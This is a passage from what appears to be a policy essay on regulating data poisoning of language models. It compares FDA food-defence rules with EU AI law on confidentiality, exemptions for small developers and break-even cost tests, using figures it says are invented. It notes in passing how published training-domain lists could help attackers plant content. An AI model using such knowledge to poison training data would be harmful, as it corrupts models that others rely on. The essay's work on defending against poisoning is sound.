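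There is also little evidence that data poisoning is already a national security problem. Hershkovitz relies on four main cases. Two are research demonstrations, one on public datasets and one on a model for choosing doses of the drug warfarin. The third is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users manipulated through conversation in 2016. The fourth is the Pravda network, whose effect on model training remains uncertain. None is a confirmed attack that harmed people through a pretrained model. Israel's cyber directorate and defence ministry supported the project, and they have an obvious interest in treating poisoning as a security matter.

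The EU has moved some way towards this arrangement. Under the 2026 regulation, a high-risk system can satisfy the cybersecurity part of Article 15 by meeting certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on the security of digital products. This spares companies a second assessment, but someone checking a product's security may have little reason to examine the text used to train its language model.

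### Who may read the plan

Any written assessment would help an attacker, so the law has to specify who may see it. Food companies asked FDA to let inspectors read food defence plans only on site, without copying or photographing them. FDA refused because an inspector might need to consult an expert at headquarters.

FDA expected two exemptions in freedom-of-information law to keep the plans from the public, one for trade secrets and one for law enforcement records whose release could endanger someone's life. Some commenters thought the plans could be classified as national security secrets, though they admitted this would be cumbersome. FDA answered that it couldn't classify a document a company had written for its own use. Inspectors therefore need background checks but not security clearances.

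AI law also has to allow for pressure to disclose, because copyright owners and researchers want to know what developers trained on. The EU's template for the public summary of training data requires providers to list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, by amount of content. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. An attacker could use such a list to choose which sites to post comments on, or which domains to buy when they lapse.

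Publishing the main data sources probably adds only modest risk, since anyone can already search Common Crawl. Exact filter settings, the results of tests with planted pages and the list of vulnerable steps would help an attacker much more. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the main sources and keep the rest confidential. If one plan covers both data quality and deliberate contamination, the assessment of attackers could be a restricted annex that most of the data team never sees.

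Open projects can't keep their filters secret in this way, so they have to rely more on countermeasures that still work when everyone knows about them, such as hashes and limits on who can change the files.

### Small developers and open datasets

The FDA estimated that its rule would affect about 4,100 small businesses, and that a company with one plant and 100 employees would spend about $13,000 a year to comply. Most companies of that size could afford it, but it would be a lot for volunteers who publish a free dataset.

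The EU mostly reduces the work for small companies instead of exempting them. They can use a simplified form for technical documentation and scale their quality management to their size, as long as it still gives the required protection. Free and open-source models are exempt from some transparency duties if they meet certain conditions. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that they lose this exemption if they pose systemic risk.

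Even a tiny organisation's data can reach many models, so it would be better to base the threshold on how many people use a developer's model and what the model can do than on the organisation's size. A popular chatbot would need a full plan, and so would an agent that runs commands in hospitals, even if it had few users. A research model that nobody else uses could be exempt if its developer kept a short note explaining why.

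Publishers of widely used datasets could have a few inexpensive duties, such as publishing hashes, logging changes, protecting the accounts that can replace files, and giving people somewhere to report suspicious content. The developers who train on these datasets would do the full assessment, since they have more money and know how they will use the data.

A heavier duty might persuade some publishers to stop publishing. That would also harm research on poisoning, because Graf and colleagues needed an open corpus with published filters to estimate how many planted comments survive. But if publishers were completely exempt, developers couldn't tell whether a file had changed since its publisher checked it.

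### Setting up a break-even test

FDA tested whether its rule would pay for itself by dividing the annual cost by the damage from one attack. For training data, the calculation should also allow for the attacks that a rule would fail to stop:

attacks needed per year = annual cost ÷ (damage from one attack × share of attacks stopped)

An "attack" here is one that would succeed under existing quality control, so poison that developers already remove doesn't count as a benefit of the rule. The rule's burden should likewise include only the extra work, loss of useful text and delays that it causes.

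In the following example, all the figures are invented, and a successful attack does $1 billion of damage.

| | Security law alone | Combined plan | Separate plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 large developers | $15 million | $30 million | $52.5 million |
| 50 small developers and publishers | $0 | $5 million | $7.5 million |
| Regulator | $5 million | $10 million | $15 million |
| Total annual cost | $20 million | $45 million | $75 million |
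| Share of attacks stopped | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| Breaks even at one attack every | 5 years | 5.6 years | 4 years |

If there would otherwise be an attack every three years, all three arrangements are worth having. To choose among them, a regulator should compare the extra cost of each with the extra attacks it stops. Moving from security law to a combined plan costs another $25 million a year and stops another 15% of attacks, which is worthwhile if there would otherwise be at least one attack every six years. Moving from a combined plan to a separate one costs another $30 million a year but stops only another 5%, which is worthwhile only if there would otherwise be an attack at least every 20 months.

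On these figures, security law alone is never the best choice, because the combined plan does better whenever attacks are frequent enough to justify either. But if data teams treat the assessment of attackers as a formality, so that the combined plan stops only 15% of attacks, the combined plan is never the best choice. A separate plan is then best if attacks would occur more often than about once every 3.6 years, and security law alone is best if they would occur once every 3.6 to 5 years.

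The choice therefore depends heavily on how seriously data teams would take the assessment. A regulator could find out by trying both kinds of plan at a few companies, then comparing how many vulnerable steps the teams found under each plan and how many marked test pages got through the filters. The damage from an attack would be much harder to establish.

If the combined plan stops 25% of attacks, it breaks even at 1.8 attacks a year if each does $100 million of damage, or at one attack every 56 years if each does $10 billion.

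The test can also show whether a law is necessary. Suppose that developers would bear only $200 million of the $1 billion, and their users the rest. The developers and publishers would pay $35 million a year for the combined plan, so it would be in their interest only if attacks happened at least once every 17 months or so. For society as a whole, the plan is worthwhile at one attack every 5.6 years. A legal duty would make the most difference if the attack rate fell between those two, because the plan would then benefit society but developers would have too little reason to adopt it on their own.
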